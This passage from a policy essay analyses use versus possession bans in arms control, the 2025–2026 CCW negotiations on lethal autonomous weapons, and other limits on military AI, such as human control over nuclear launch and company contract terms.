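which simplifies to δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. Each state must therefore value a point in the next round at no less than half a point now.

Now suppose that both states have destroyed their stocks and one has secretly rebuilt them. The victim must rebuild before it can retaliate, so the attacker collects 5 points in each of the first three rounds. Attacking is then worth 5(1 + δ + δ²) + δ³/(1 − δ), and restraint holds only if δ³ ≥ 0.5, or δ is at least about 0.79.

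A state with a discount factor of 0.7 would keep a use ban but break a possession ban. For that state, restraint is worth 10 points, while attacking is worth about 7.3 if retaliation comes in the next round and about 12.1 if it takes three rounds. If the victim can never retaliate, attacking is always worth more than restraint. Ethiopia in 1935 and the Kurds of Halabja in 1988 were close to that position.

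The attacker's advantage depends on secrecy. If inspectors discover the new stock two rounds before the attack, the victim can start rebuilding then and retaliate one round after the attack, which brings the threshold back to 0.5. A use ban lets a state keep its own stock, so it can retaliate without knowing what its enemy has in storage. A possession ban removes that protection, so the state needs verification that detects an enemy's new stock early enough for it to rebuild its own.

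Few possession bans provide this. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts only two major non-nuclear agreements since 1945 that required verification: the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) and a treaty on conventional forces in Europe that has since been abandoned.

States accept unverified possession bans partly because they can retaliate by other means, an option the game leaves out. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Western governments suspected that Iraq might use biological weapons. France said it would not respond in kind, according to Hayashi (2021), in *International Law and the Problem of Change*. President Bush warned Saddam Hussein that Iraq would pay a "terrible price", and the response under consideration was to destroy much of its economy and civilian infrastructure. A state with such options needs biological weapons much less than the players in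 the game do.

The game also assumes that everyone can see an attack and identify the attacker, which is often untrue of hacking. It leaves out allies, moral objections and accidents, and assumes that keeping a stockpile has no drawbacks. A real stockpile can leak, as at Bari in 1943, or tempt its owner to strike first. The lower threshold for a use ban therefore doesn't prove that the world is safer when states keep the weapons.

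In practice, the victim of cheating does not always respond. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiations. Early detection is of little help if the government then does nothing. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, adds that one must understand why adversaries negotiate at all before asking how they could enforce a deal.

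### Do use bans become possession bans?

If a use ban is easier to agree on, states might start with one and widen it later. Hayashi describes no-first-use of biological weapons as the first step towards a complete ban. In 1968 Britain told the disarmament talks in Geneva that the 1925 Protocol would leave a risk of large-scale use even if every state joined, because states could still make the weapons and retaliate with them. Britain proposed a ban on possession that built directly on the existing ban on use.

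The table lists eleven cases in which states adopted binding rules restricting the use of a weapon or method of warfare, and several measures that first restricted testing, possession or trade. Most entries appear in Scharre and Lamberth's survey of past arms control. A "wider ban" here means a global treaty that forbids all its parties to develop, produce or stockpile the weapon. The intervals are between the years when states adopted or signed the agreements.

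| Instrument | Year | Acts banned | Years until a wider ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| St Petersburg Declaration (small explosive projectiles) | 1868 | Use | None |
| Hague declaration (expanding bullets) | 1899 | Use | None |
| Hague rules (air attack) | 1899, 1907 | Dropping explosives from balloons; bombing undefended cities | None |
| Geneva Protocol (biological weapons) | 1925 | Use | 47 |
| Geneva Protocol (chemical weapons) | 1925 | Use | 68 |
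| London Naval Treaty (submarines) | 1930 | Some attacks on merchant ships | None |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 1963 | Nuclear tests, except underground | 54, without the nuclear powers |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1968 | Manufacture and acquisition by most parties; transfer | 49, without the nuclear powers |
| Environmental Modification Convention | 1976 | Hostile use with serious effects | None |
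| CCW Protocol I (fragments that X-rays cannot detect) | 1980 | Use | None |
| CCW Protocol II (landmines) | 1980 | Some uses | 17, for anti-personnel mines |
| CCW Protocol III (incendiary weapons) | 1980 | Some uses | None |
| Australia Group (chemical precursors) | 1985 | Export without a licence | 8 |
| CCW Protocol IV (blinding lasers) | 1995 | Use and transfer | None |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions | 2008 | Use, possession and transfer | Wide from the start |
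| Wassenaar controls (hacking tools) | 2013 | Export without a licence | None |
| American anti-satellite pledge | 2022 | Destructive missile tests | None |

States later banned possession of three of the eleven: biological weapons, chemical weapons and anti-personnel mines. They may still do so for some of the others. The ban on blinding lasers is only 31 years old, and states took more than twice that long to move from banning the use of chemical weapons to banning their possession. But the ban on small explosive projectiles is 158 years old, and states still haven't banned possession. States can also ban use and possession together without first agreeing on a specific use ban, as they did with cluster munitions.

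A use ban can work well without leading to a wider ban. Scharre and Lamberth rate the bans on expanding bullets, undetectable fragments and blinding lasers as successful. Police forces and private owners use expanding bullets, so a possession ban would disrupt a lawful market for little benefit, since armies mostly avoid using them already. However, Scharre and Lamberth count an agreement as successful if states show restraint, and that restraint may have other causes. They also rate the convention on environmental modification as successful, although cloud seeding had barely worked as a weapon.

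The histories behind the three wider bans differ. With landmines, states adopted the wider ban to replace a rule that had failed. Scharre and Lamberth list three attempts to regulate a weapon's use without banning it completely, and rate the results as failed for submarines, unsuccessful for landmines and mixed for incendiaries. They argue that complicated limits tend to break down in war, when armies find practical reasons to stretch them. The treaties on mines and cluster munitions appear simpler because their drafters put the exceptions into the definitions.

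With chemical and biological weapons, the use ban gave later negotiators a widely accepted rule to build on. But it was still incomplete when states moved on to banning possession, because many still had reservations to the 1925 Protocol and had promised only not to use the weapons first. The possession bans helped complete the use ban for Ireland, Britain and France, which, according to Hayashi, withdrew their reservations in 1972, 1991 and 1996 respectively.

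### Other reasons bans widen

Low demand for a weapon could explain both a ban on its use and a ban on its possession, even if neither ban caused the other. Scharre and Lamberth observe that many successful agreements cover weapons that aren't particularly effective, and suggest that after the Cold War many governments thought they were giving up mines they weren't using anyway.

Governments also choose which weapons to negotiate about for their own reasons. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), they seek advantage as well as disarmament and stability, so a state may support a ban because it would weaken a rival more than itself. The National Institute for Public Policy doubts that hostile states will limit any capability they consider critical to their goals. A survey of attempted agreements can't fully correct for this selection, because it leaves out weapons that nobody tried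 to restrict.

Political shocks help explain when governments moved from banning use to banning possession. Talks on banning possession began more than forty years after the 1925 Geneva Protocol, during the controversy over Vietnam, and the Chemical Weapons Convention followed Iraq's gas attacks and the end of the Cold War. The Protocol was in force throughout, so it can't by itself explain why governments acted when they did.

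Later shocks can undo an agreement. Scharre and Lamberth (2022) noted that Finland and Ukraine suggested in 2014 that they might leave the Mine Ban Treaty. Finland has since left, and Ukraine has tried to. Scharre and Lamberth also rated American and Soviet or Russian limits on nuclear arsenals as successful, but the last of these, New START, expired in February 2026, the Swedish research institute SIPRI (2026) reports.

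Campaigns clearly helped restrict landmines and cluster munitions, including in countries that refused to join the treaties. In 2014, for example, the United States promised not to use anti-personnel mines outside the Korean Peninsula. But the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, whose work Scharre and Lamberth review, considers public opinion "far from decisive". Campaigners against nuclear weapons won a treaty in 2017, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

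Scharre and Lamberth consider a weapon's military value the most important influence on whether states want to restrict it. Nuclear weapons cause more suffering than gas, but their owners keep them because nothing else has the same effect. Gas has some military value because it forces enemy soldiers to wear masks, which make it harder for them to see, breathe and shoot accurately. Most states nevertheless decided that this wasn't worth the suffering and the risk of retaliation. Military value explains well why states treat gas and nuclear weapons differently, but it doesn't explain why they waited until 1993 to ban the possession of gas.

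A use ban may also help restrict other weapons. Scharre and Lamberth argue that the 1868 ban on small explosive projectiles helped bring about the 1899 ban on expanding bullets, and that the Mine Ban Treaty probably made the cluster munitions treaty possible. Negotiators can copy language and arguments that governments have already accepted. This supports a weaker version of the stepping-stone claim, in which an earlier ban makes a later one easier to negotiate but doesn't give states a reason to want it.

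Disarmament campaigners have worried that partial measures could delay a full ban. UNIDIR's *A Prohibition on Nuclear Weapons* describes several possible orders, including a treaty that prohibits the weapons before states eliminate them and a step-by-step approach that leaves prohibition until the end. The campaign group Article 36 (2014) favoured an immediate ban. It argued that the step-by-step approach had become an excuse for inaction and helped legitimise keeping nuclear weapons.

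The spread of gas programmes before the Second World War gives this objection some support. But the 1925 Protocol didn't prevent a later possession ban, and the proposals to restrict production and exports in the 1920s had failed for unrelated reasons. A narrow ban is more likely to delay a wider one when states could realistically have agreed on the wider one instead.

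## Autonomous weapons: how limits on use outlasted limits on manufacture

Negotiators on autonomous weapons kept a rule on manufacture in their working draft for more than eight months before dropping it. They were meeting in the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which is open to all 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In 2023 the parties had asked the group to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in United Nations, 2025). This left open whether the result would be a treaty or voluntary guidelines.

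The group met for thirty days over three years. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked from a "rolling text" that he revised as governments commented. Armies were using autonomous weapons in battle while the talks went on. *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a briefing by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, names Ukraine as one example.

### The December 2025 draft

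The 18 December 2025 version of the *Rolling text* from the GGE on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) defines these systems broadly, by their ability to select and engage targets without a human operator. A system still counts if an operator has set the target's parameters beforehand or uses it only to damage objects.

Paragraph III.1 prohibits using any system that is inherently indiscriminate, causes unnecessary suffering or is otherwise incapable of complying with IHL. III.2 prohibits using any system whose effects the attacker cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires in the circumstances. III.3 prohibits using LAWS to attack civilians or civilian objects.

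Armies could use other systems, but only in accordance with IHL and with "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The draft lists ways to achieve this. Commanders would limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. They would also need a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism that makes it destroy or disable itself. The system could not significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, for instance by learning during the mission.

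Under paragraph III.4, which covers the stages before use, states "shall refrain from manufacturing, otherwise acquiring, stockpiling, or transferring" systems that nobody could use in compliance with IHL. They could keep, acquire or transfer such systems only for training and to develop countermeasures, much as the Mine Ban Treaty lets its parties keep some mines. They would have to hold as few as possible and destroy them when no longer needed.

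Development is not on the list in paragraph III.4, so a state that designed an unlawful system but never manufactured it would not have broken that paragraph. Paragraph III.8 separately requires states to take the prohibitions and other measures "into account" when they design and develop LAWS.

### A rule on manufacture that depended on the rules on use

To apply III.4, a government would first have to decide whether anyone could ever use the system lawfully. The ban on making it would apply only if the government decided that no one could.

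A drone might circle over an area, recognise vehicles by their shape and heat, and attack whatever it identifies as a tank. If its operators could not predict whether it would hit a bus in a city, III.2 would forbid the attack. In a desert empty except for an enemy armoured column, using the same drone might comply with every rule. Because the drone has at least one lawful use, III.4 would let a state build ten thousand of them and sell them abroad.

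Paragraph III.4 therefore covered far fewer systems than the paragraphs on use did. Older bans on possession are broader. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state may not hold a toxic chemical for use as a weapon, even if it plans to attack only soldiers in a desert. The Mine Ban Treaty defines anti-personnel mines by how they work, so a mine is illegal even in a fenced field that no civilian will enter.

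Each state would also have judged its own weapons, probably through a weapons review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I already requires such reviews, but it does not expressly require states to stop building a weapon that fails. III.4 would have added that requirement for weapons with no lawful use, and would have applied it to governments outside the protocol too. But the draft did not provide for declarations or inspections, so other states might have learned of a bad judgement only after an attack.

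The paragraph could still have mattered for exports, because a government would have broken the commitment by selling a system it knew to be indiscriminate, even before the buyer used it.

### The removal of former paragraph 34

UNODA (2026) lists another rolling text on 5 June, a draft report on 7 July and a revised report on 3 September. The provisions became numbered paragraphs in the July version. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes paragraphs 31 to 34 of that version as prohibitions, and paragraph 32 as the ban on using systems with unpredictable effects. That ban was III.2 in December, so the order suggests that III.4 became paragraph 34.

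On the morning of Thursday 3 September, with a day and a half left, In den Bosch told delegates that he had removed former paragraph 34. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explained that some delegations, which he did not name, could not accept "shall" because it implied treaty language, while "should" risked watering down existing obligations. He said the subject might return in future negotiations on an instrument.

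Austria's delegate expressed regret over the deletion of a paragraph that "contained manufacturing and other issues". Brazil and Belgium regretted it too, though Brazil expected future work to resolve the matter. Armenia had wanted the text to address the transfer of autonomous weapons and the risk that they would reach the wrong hands.

None of these governments made its support conditional on restoring the paragraph. Switzerland called the revised text a possible "landing zone" and warned that further deletions could endanger the whole package. South Korea was ready to accept the text as it stood. The United States and Russia both wanted more changes, but neither mentioned the deletion in its first response.

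The dispute over "shall" and "should" only partly explains this outcome, because the negotiators faced a similar problem with the rules on use and kept them. Several of the surviving paragraphs use "must". Türkiye said on 4 September, according to another UN transcript, that it could accept the word because it understood those paragraphs to reflect each state's existing obligations.

That solution works for rules on use because IHL already forbids indiscriminate attacks. It is much less clear whether every state already has a duty not to manufacture a weapon whose use would be illegal. Several governments accepted the text only because it created no new law, and a paragraph on manufacture would have looked like new law.

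Governments may also have wanted to protect their arms industries. Türkiye stated for the record that the report should not affect legitimate research, development and industrial activities, or require anyone to share source code or training data. India later warned against impeding research and stigmatising new technology. Neither country connected these concerns to paragraph 34, so they are only a possible motive for its removal.

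### What the adopted report contains

The group adopted its final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, on 4 September, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Delegates had stopped the clock that afternoon so they could finish in the evening. The table compares the December draft with the adopted report, as In den Bosch and several governments described it around the time of adoption.

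| Subject | December 2025 draft | Report of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Three prohibitions; other systems only in accordance with IHL | Prohibitions and regulations on use remain |
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement" |
| Manufacture, stockpiling and transfer | States "shall refrain" if no lawful use is possible | Paragraph removed |
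| Design and development | States must take the prohibitions and other measures into account | Measures to reduce risks at various stages of a weapon's life |
| Weapons reviews | States should review new systems and significant changes to existing ones | Each state reviews under its own obligations; modified systems left for later |
| Changes by the system itself | No significant change to mission parameters without a human | Limits left for later |

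The report characterises LAWS by what they can do, so a weapon with an autonomous mode counts as a LAWS even if its designers expected soldiers to choose most of the targets. Before the report's adoption, In den Bosch recorded that the group had rejected proposals based on a system's purpose or primary function. The ban on blinding lasers, by contrast, covers only weapons "specifically designed" to blind.

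A government can accept such a broad definition more easily when the rules restrict use, because it can keep the weapon and switch off the autonomous mode. A ban on making everything that fits the definition would affect many more programmes, although III.4 had avoided this by covering only systems with no lawful use.

In den Bosch also explained how the characterisation treats groups of targets. If commanders pick out a particular enemy formation and send a weapon against it, they have determined the group themselves. If they set the weapon to search for a class of objects, such as tanks, and it selects which ones to attack, it remains a LAWS. Operators nearly always set some limits on a target, so a definition that excluded every weapon with such limits would cover almost nothing.

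The negotiators changed "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement", which might seem to allow control by something other than a person. Greece preferred the original but accepted the new phrase because the text made clear that humans exercise the control, according to a United Nations transcript. Italy described this control as direct or indirect. Türkiye said the words did not require constant direct human control in every phase of an attack. A weapon that chooses its own targets after launch can meet the requirement, as long as people have set suitable limits.

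The paragraph on weapons reviews also gives governments considerable discretion. In den Bosch said he had changed its wording to reflect their different obligations. Türkiye, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, said it would conduct reviews only in line with its own obligations. The December draft would have had states review any modification that significantly affected how a system found and attacked targets. A week after the adoption, France and the United States listed reviews of modified systems among the unresolved issues.

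The same happened to limits on systems that change their own missions. On the afternoon of 4 September, Türkiye was still explaining how it understood paragraph 36(d), on mission parameters. The following week, France listed limits on a system's ability to modify those parameters among the missing elements, so negotiators may have dropped or weakened these limits in the last few hours of the talks. Austria complained of "partly fundamental changes" that a few delegations proposed at the last minute.

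Some requirements on design survived in a looser form. Under the December draft, states should ensure that commanders and operators understood what a system could do and what effects to expect. In den Bosch changed this to a requirement that the system *can* be understood, since nobody can guarantee understanding. In a further United Nations transcript, he also described removing "adequate" from a passage on predictability and extending the passage to cover a system's effects as well as its operation. This would make the passage stricter, because a weapon can follow its programming reliably and still hit something its operators did not expect.

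Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) concluded that the group's report did not capture all the progress made but was a sufficient basis for negotiations. Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on human control and of ethical considerations. The report, which is not binding, recommended that the CCW's review conference in November endorse its contents and decide by consensus how to continue the work.

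### Governments' positions before the review conference

The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records a preparatory meeting in September where governments set out what they wanted next. Russia saw no convincing argument for additional preventive restrictions or prohibitions, but wanted the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to continue as a forum for discussion. Its delegate said that humans should control these weapons but that each state should choose how, and argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war.

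The United States wanted more detailed discussion and asked for a mandate of several years, with more meetings and possibly subgroups on legal and technical questions. It wanted the group to explain in detail how existing law applies, and governments to voluntarily share information about their practice. The American delegate did not rule out an instrument, but the United States has favoured voluntary guidelines over a treaty.

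China welcomed the report and asked for a "mutually acceptable mandate" reached by consensus, without saying whether the mandate should include a treaty. India wanted further deliberation and a place for states to compare how they apply the agreed points. Türkiye had already said that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument.

European governments disagreed more about tactics than about the need for rules. Austria wanted to negotiate a protocol immediately and said another round of discussions would settle nothing. Switzerland also wanted a binding instrument, but was open to combining it with political commitments. France could support negotiations but offered to look for a mandate that everyone would accept. Britain called for a new mandate with broad support and did not ask for a treaty. Italy wanted an agreed approach within the CCW.

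Support for negotiations had been growing. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations. By September 2026, more than 70 countries had taken that position, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). South Africa was among those calling for a negotiating mandate, but it warned against moving the talks outside the CCW, where the major military powers might not take part.

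### The General Assembly vote

On 29 October 2026 the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament and includes every UN member, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to urge the CCW's parties to start negotiating "an instrument" on these weapons. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) lists the five opponents as the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel.

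The vote, with 163 states in favour and five against, showed how isolated the opponents of negotiations were. However, the text was easier to support because the word "instrument" could mean something weaker than a treaty. The vote also could not bind the CCW, which decides by consensus, so two of the five opponents, the United States and Russia, could still block the same decision in Geneva.

### The mandate of November 2026

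Two proposals for the next stage were already circulating, both aimed at a protocol, which would be legally binding. Seven countries from different regions wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. On 23 October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador chairing the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a "draft protocol" by the end.

The review conference opened on 16 November and ended in the early hours of Saturday 21 November. It gave the GGE two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. According to Jurist, the parties will not decide whether this is a binding protocol or a non-binding framework until the drafting is complete, though the group can recommend either. The states that wanted a treaty got a drafting process with an end date, but not the commitment to a protocol that was in Schialer's proposal.

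CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker result to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia. The American delegation favoured voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing international humanitarian law covered autonomous weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported such a protocol or were open to negotiating one.

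The Swiss foreign ministry and the conference's president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. Both reactions are reasonable, because after more than ten years of discussing the weapons the parties now have two years to draft rules on them, but any state can still insist at the end that the rules be voluntary. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Al-Monitor (2026) reported in March that In den Bosch already expected that deadline to be missed.

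*Lowest Common Denominator* (Geith 2026) helps explain why a decade of these talks produced so little convergence. Using text analysis and a new dataset, it finds that several great powers consistently opposed new rules, while weaker states formed coalitions to increase their influence. Geith finds that the opposition and the coalitions together made the two sides less likely to converge through the concessions one would expect under a consensus rule.

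The treaty's supporters can avoid part of this problem by using Article 8 of the CCW, which lets any party propose a new protocol. The UN Secretary-General then asks all the parties for their views and, as Stop Killer Robots explains, must convene a negotiating conference if a majority agrees. A majority of the 128 parties is 65, and by August 2026, 66 had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text.

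That is only one more than necessary, and some of the 66 may not want to force a vote against the United States and Russia. A conference could start without those two governments' approval, but they could refuse to join any treaty it produced. Its supporters would have to choose, as Canada did over landmines in the 1990s, between a stronger treaty without the main military powers and a weaker one with them.

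The two-year timetable does not prevent governments from proposing the manufacturing paragraph again. The objection that In den Bosch reported would disappear if the instrument is to be a protocol, because "shall" would be normal treaty language, but it remains if the instrument is to be voluntary. The undecided legal status therefore affects both what the drafters can write about manufacture and how strictly states must follow the instrument.

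### What the Red Cross and campaigners would prohibit

The ICRC wants to ban some autonomous weapons and limit the use of the rest. In its August working paper, it proposed banning the development and use of LAWS that target people. The ban would cover systems triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, wording close to the Mine Ban Treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine. It would also cover systems whose target profile represents a person, such as software trained to recognise a soldier's outline.

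The ICRC gives three main reasons. Software might attack soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. Police forces might adopt the weapons, although human rights law allows them to use force only as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals might acquire or modify them. The last two dangers exist as soon as the weapons are available, so they are reasons to limit development as well as use in war.

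For other systems, the ICRC would restrict attacks to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Many other objects are lawful targets only temporarily. An army may use a civilian bus to carry troops in the morning and return it to civilian use by the afternoon. A weapon trained to attack that bus may strike it after its return. This mistake is much less likely with a warship. The restriction would apply only to use, so states could keep making systems able to attack other objects.

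The ICRC's two additions do not mention manufacture, stockpiling or transfer, but the ICRC also asked governments to preserve paragraphs 31 to 34 of the July draft, which included the rule on manufacture. The two requests would have been considerably stronger together. If a protocol outlawed every use of anti-personnel LAWS, its parties would have no lawful use for those weapons, and a rule like III.4 would then also forbid making, storing and selling them. Negotiators could therefore have widened that rule by adding a prohibition on use.

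Stop Killer Robots also wants to prohibit anti-personnel systems and to require "meaningful human control" over other autonomous weapons. Its August briefing does not divide the proposed prohibition into development, manufacture, transfer and use. The coalition wanted negotiations to last one year and said that starting them mattered more than the choice of forum. It also worried that the talks' growing focus on compliance with existing law would obscure the wider reasons for keeping humans in control of force.

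Human Rights Watch (2026) likewise asked governments to adopt the draft as it stood or in a stronger form, and in particular to keep its paragraph on human judgement. All three organisations accepted a text they considered incomplete because they hoped to use it as the starting point for a treaty. Their acceptance made it easier for governments to postpone the question of manufacture.

### The argument that existing law is enough

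Opponents of a new treaty point out that international humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons, which nobody in the talks disputes. A commander may not launch an indiscriminate attack with a drone any more than with artillery. Responsibility stays with people and states because a machine has no legal duties. The opponents argue that a separate treaty could add confusion or prohibit weapons that might hit military targets more accurately than soldiers do. Russia makes the strongest version of this argument, while the United States accepts that governments should explain in more detail how the existing rules apply.

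Supporters of a treaty reply that the states that wrote international humanitarian law (IHL) expected people to make each targeting decision. IHL requires an attacker to distinguish soldiers from civilians and weigh the expected harm, but it does not specify how far in advance a person may make that assessment, or how much a system may do afterwards. Austria warned that without common rules, each government would develop its own interpretation.

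The disagreement is clearest over weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which they would not create a significant risk of IHL violations. An opponent of a ban can answer that IHL already forbids attacks that violate it, so a ban would newly prohibit only lawful uses. The ICRC considers those uses too rare to justify relying on each army's judgement during a war. Whether to ban these weapons depends partly on how well they can recognise people who are surrendering or injured, which a government may not know until it has tested them outside the laboratory.

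The argument that existing law is enough is weaker for manufacture than for use. IHL mainly regulates the conduct of war, and an Article 36 review cannot stop a state that ignores the result. An agreement that only restates existing law will therefore regulate attacks far more than manufacture.

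## Nuclear launch, political pledges and company contracts: other limits on military AI

Governments and companies have also set limits on military AI outside the CCW talks. Some concern a single decision, such as launching a nuclear weapon, and others cover a system from its design to its use in battle. None bans the development, production or possession of any type of military AI.

| Limit | Stages it reaches | Standing |
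|---|---|---|
| US–China statement on nuclear launch (2024) | Use | Political statement |
| UN General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command (2025) | Deployment and use | Not binding |
| American-led declaration on military AI (2023) | Development, testing, deployment and use | Not binding |
| Summits on responsible military AI (2023, 2024, 2026) | Development, testing, deployment and use | Not binding |
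| US defence department directive on autonomous weapons (2023 version) | Development, testing, deployment and use | Binds the department, which can change it |
| Anthropic's terms for the US defence department | Use | Contracts, since cancelled |
| OpenAI's agreement with the US defence department (2026) | Deployment and use | Contract |

### Human control over nuclear launch

On 16 November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). The statement covers only the decision to use these weapons, so both countries may still use AI to detect incoming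 missiles, analyse an attack or propose a response.

Britain, France and the United States had made a broader promise in a paper for the 2022 Non-Proliferation Treaty conference. They said that humans would control and take part in all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to warning and analysis. In September 1983, for example, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. Petrov had no authority to launch missiles. If software had done his job and passed on the warning, a human leader would still have made the final decision, but with worse information and only minutes to act.

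On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly demanded that humans control and oversee the whole system for commanding nuclear weapons until states eliminate the weapons (*Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, 2025). It also urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies confirming that AI will not start a decision to use nuclear weapons.

The resolution is not binding, and the governments it most concerns were divided over it. The Assembly's First Committee voted 115 to 8 for it in November 2025, with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3*, from the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, identifies rivalry between states and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear countries as the resolution's main limits.

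By late 2026 these commitments were still only political. The United States had voted against the Assembly's resolution, which was worded more broadly than its 2024 statement with China, but the vote did not withdraw that statement. Russia had joined neither that statement nor the 2022 paper. The failed 2026 Non-Proliferation Treaty conference added no commitment on human control. The Assembly had put the subject on its agenda again for the session that began in September 2026.

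### Why a promise about a decision is hard to check

Outside observers can detect a nuclear test from the shaking of the ground and a destroyed satellite from its debris, but they can't tell whether a missile was launched by software or by a president. To check in advance whether software could launch one, inspectors would have to study the software, its connections to other systems and the orders given to crews. They might also learn how to block or fake a launch order, so no nuclear power is likely to let them in. This is an extreme case of the problem Coe and Vaynman describe. The next software update could also make any inspection out of date.

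Human control is also a matter of degree. If an officer has thirty seconds to approve a recommendation from a system that has never been wrong in an exercise, the officer may have little real choice, but a government could still truthfully describe this as human control.

The Soviet Union's Perimeter shows how little outsiders may know about a nuclear launch system. Soviet engineers built it in the 1980s to pass launch orders to missiles if an attack had killed the country's leaders. Western specialists learned about it only in the 1990s and then disagreed about whether it could operate without people. By most accounts, a small crew in a bunker had to give the final order.

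A promise not to automate nuclear launch may hold without inspections, because no leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war by mistake. But leaders are tempted to automate because they fear being too slow, and a rival's published policy does little to reduce that fear.

Keeping a person in charge of the launch does not remove other dangers. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* warns of flawed language models and enemies tampering with the data that AI systems rely on. It adds that the Pentagon plans to connect its nuclear and conventional command systems. An enemy that hacked the shared system to disrupt a conventional campaign could then appear to be attacking the nuclear arsenal.

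### The 2023 declaration and the summits

The United States presented its *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in February 2023 and revised it that November, dropping the 2022 promise on nuclear weapons. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, including most NATO members but not China or Russia.

The declaration covers all military AI, including software that only gives advice. It says that during development, states should reduce unintended bias, use methods and data that others in the organisation can audit, and have senior officials oversee the applications with the most serious consequences. States should also test each system for clearly defined uses throughout its life, and check that systems that keep learning have not lost their safety features. During use, trained operators should understand a system's limits and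 be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways.

The declaration therefore covers earlier stages than the CCW report's rules on attacks, but it addresses how carefully states build military AI without limiting which systems they may build. It prohibits nothing that existing law allows. A government could follow every recommendation and still produce a fully autonomous weapon that targets people.

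The Netherlands and South Korea organised a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which began in The Hague in February 2023. About 60 states, including the United States and China, supported a short call there for responsible development and use of military AI. At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, 61 states endorsed a more detailed "Blueprint for Action", which called for testing, legal reviews and appropriate human involvement, and repeated the 2022 language on nuclear weapons. China did not endorse it, although Xi agreed to the narrower statement with Biden two months later.

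SIPRI (2025) counts the Seoul plan among the few government initiatives that directly address AI in nuclear forces. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final text, and the United States and China did not. One reason may be that the texts had become more detailed, but the change of government in Washington probably mattered too.

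In November 2025 the UN General Assembly's First Committee approved a general resolution on military AI by 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Russia voted against it, as did the United States, which had organised the narrower 2023 declaration under its previous president.

### American policy on autonomous weapons

The defence department has had its own rules on autonomy in weapons since 2012, in Directive 3000.09, and the current version dates from January 2023. Under the directive, autonomous weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not require a human to approve each attack, though people often read it that way. An officer may exercise enough judgement by deciding where and when to release a weapon and what kinds of target it can attack, even if the weapon then picks the targets itself.

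Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before formal development begins and again before the armed forces receive them. The officials check, among other things, that engineers have tested the weapon under realistic conditions and that it will stay within the limits of time and place set by the commander. If it can't stay within them, it should stop or prompt the operator for instructions. Human-supervised weapons that defend a base or ship against sudden attacks are exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need.

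Unlike any of the international commitments on military AI, this procedure lets officials stop a weapon before anyone builds it. But it binds only the department, which can rewrite it without asking Congress or another government. The directive also does not prohibit any type of autonomous weapon outright.

### What Anthropic's contract terms forbade

A company that supplies AI to an army can write limits into its contract. Anthropic had done this with Claude, a general-purpose language model that American defence and intelligence agencies had used since 2024. Its terms for the defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, allowed intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

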